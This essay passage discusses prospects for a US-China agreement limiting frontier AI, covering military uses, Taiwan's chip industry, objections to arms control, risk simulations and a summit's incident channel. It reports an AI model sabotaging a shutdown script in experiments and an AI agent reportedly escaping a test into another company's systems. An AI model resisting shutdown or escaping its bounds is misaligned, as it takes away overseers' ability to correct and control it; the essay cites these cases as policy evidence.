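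General-purpose models make military uses of AI hard to handle in a treaty. A state can give up poison gas and keep the rest of its chemical industry, but the same model that writes a company's software may also find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. A limit on training such models would therefore restrain the military even if the treaty didn't mention it.

However, much military AI would fall below a training threshold. A drone that recognises tanks can use a small, specialised model, and armies could keep improving such systems under a cap. The strongest military reason to refuse is the hope of a decisive advantage from frontier AI, such as the ability to find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces. China has more to fear from this than the United States, because its arsenal is much smaller. An American government confident of gaining this ability first might therefore refuse an agreement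 that China would want.

### Taiwan

Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. Beijing already treats technology and Taiwan as connected. Before the May summit, NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy group, described China's priorities as the "Three Ts" of trade, technology and Taiwan. These include easier access to technology and American restraint in arms sales to the island. An AI agreement negotiated alongside these demands could fail over a weapons sale, or Taiwan's government could fear that Washington had traded the island's security for a promise about data centres.

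Taiwan's chip factories also make a crisis there more dangerous to the American lead in AI than to China's position. A blockade would cut off most new chips for American companies, apart from the share that TSMC now makes in Arizona. China would lose foreign chips too, but Huawei could continue with parts made at home. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they might decide that stopping its supply of chips was worth the enormous risk. A verified pause would weaken that motive, which gives even Americans whose main concern is Taiwan a reason to support an agreement.

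### The argument that any agreement would be a mistake

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose limits of any kind. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. They also consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to helping with a cyberattack within hours.

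Their alternative is for the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent. They cite estimates that this leverage will last five to ten years.

Unequal enforcement is a serious concern because journalists, courts and whistleblowers would make it harder to hide a banned programme in the United States than in China. This is a good reason to reject a treaty that relies on each state to police itself, but a weaker reason to reject one with foreign inspectors and chip counts. The historical record is also mixed. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's work, though Washington later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and withdrew.

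Parts of the argument also conflict. Denying China chips everywhere requires much of the same tracking that a treaty would, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how badly the present controls leak. They also report experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. If future systems behave similarly, an American lead would not protect Americans from a system that American companies could not control.

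The case for keeping the American lead is strongest for someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely and Chinese dominance would be very bad. That person would see much to lose from a pause and little to gain. But the lead may not last even without a pause. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that export controls have slowed China's progress, but says they only delay its catching up.

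### Why rivals might agree anyway

Countries do not have to be friends to reach an agreement. The economists and strategists who developed the theory of arms control around 1960 defined it as cooperation between potential enemies. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, before it pays for monitoring, even if it does not care about the other's welfare. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money it does not spend on racing.

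In Gan's simulations of a scenario that assumes great danger, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A joint pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27% if it lasts 12 months and to 7% if it lasts 24. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI can then make the world safe. If the other country's programme remains dangerous afterwards, the risk is still 79% even with the 24-month pause, which gives each government a strong reason to care how safe the other's research is.

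Smaller forms of cooperation are worthwhile under much weaker assumptions. Xiao cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into Hugging Face's systems, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, thinks the two countries could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" while they compete. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. These shared concerns are enough to justify common tests and warnings, but a limit on frontier training would require both governments to believe that continuing the race is more dangerous than losing it.

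### Expectations of the September summit

Few analysts expected the Washington summit to produce limits on AI. A week beforehand, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought it would be enough for the presidents to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said there was a growing need for cooperation. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) added in its headline that readers shouldn't count them out either. The Center for American Progress wanted more from the summit, because it thought companies and researchers might not work seriously on slowing AI until at least one government had named a slowdown as a possibility.

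The dialogue and incident channel that came out of the summit divided opinion. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group had already said in Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) that a notification system would set a precedent for other countries. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that analysts thought the AI channel might be the most consequential result of the visit. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute called the summit "pageantry and procrastination", and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that it left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

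Bresnick saw little progress on AI. He expected the channel to be of little use because China finds it hard to share information in a crisis, and he thought binding rules were "off the table" because neither side wanted to slow down. He hoped at most that each government would come to understand the other's position better. By early December, no incident had publicly tested the channel.
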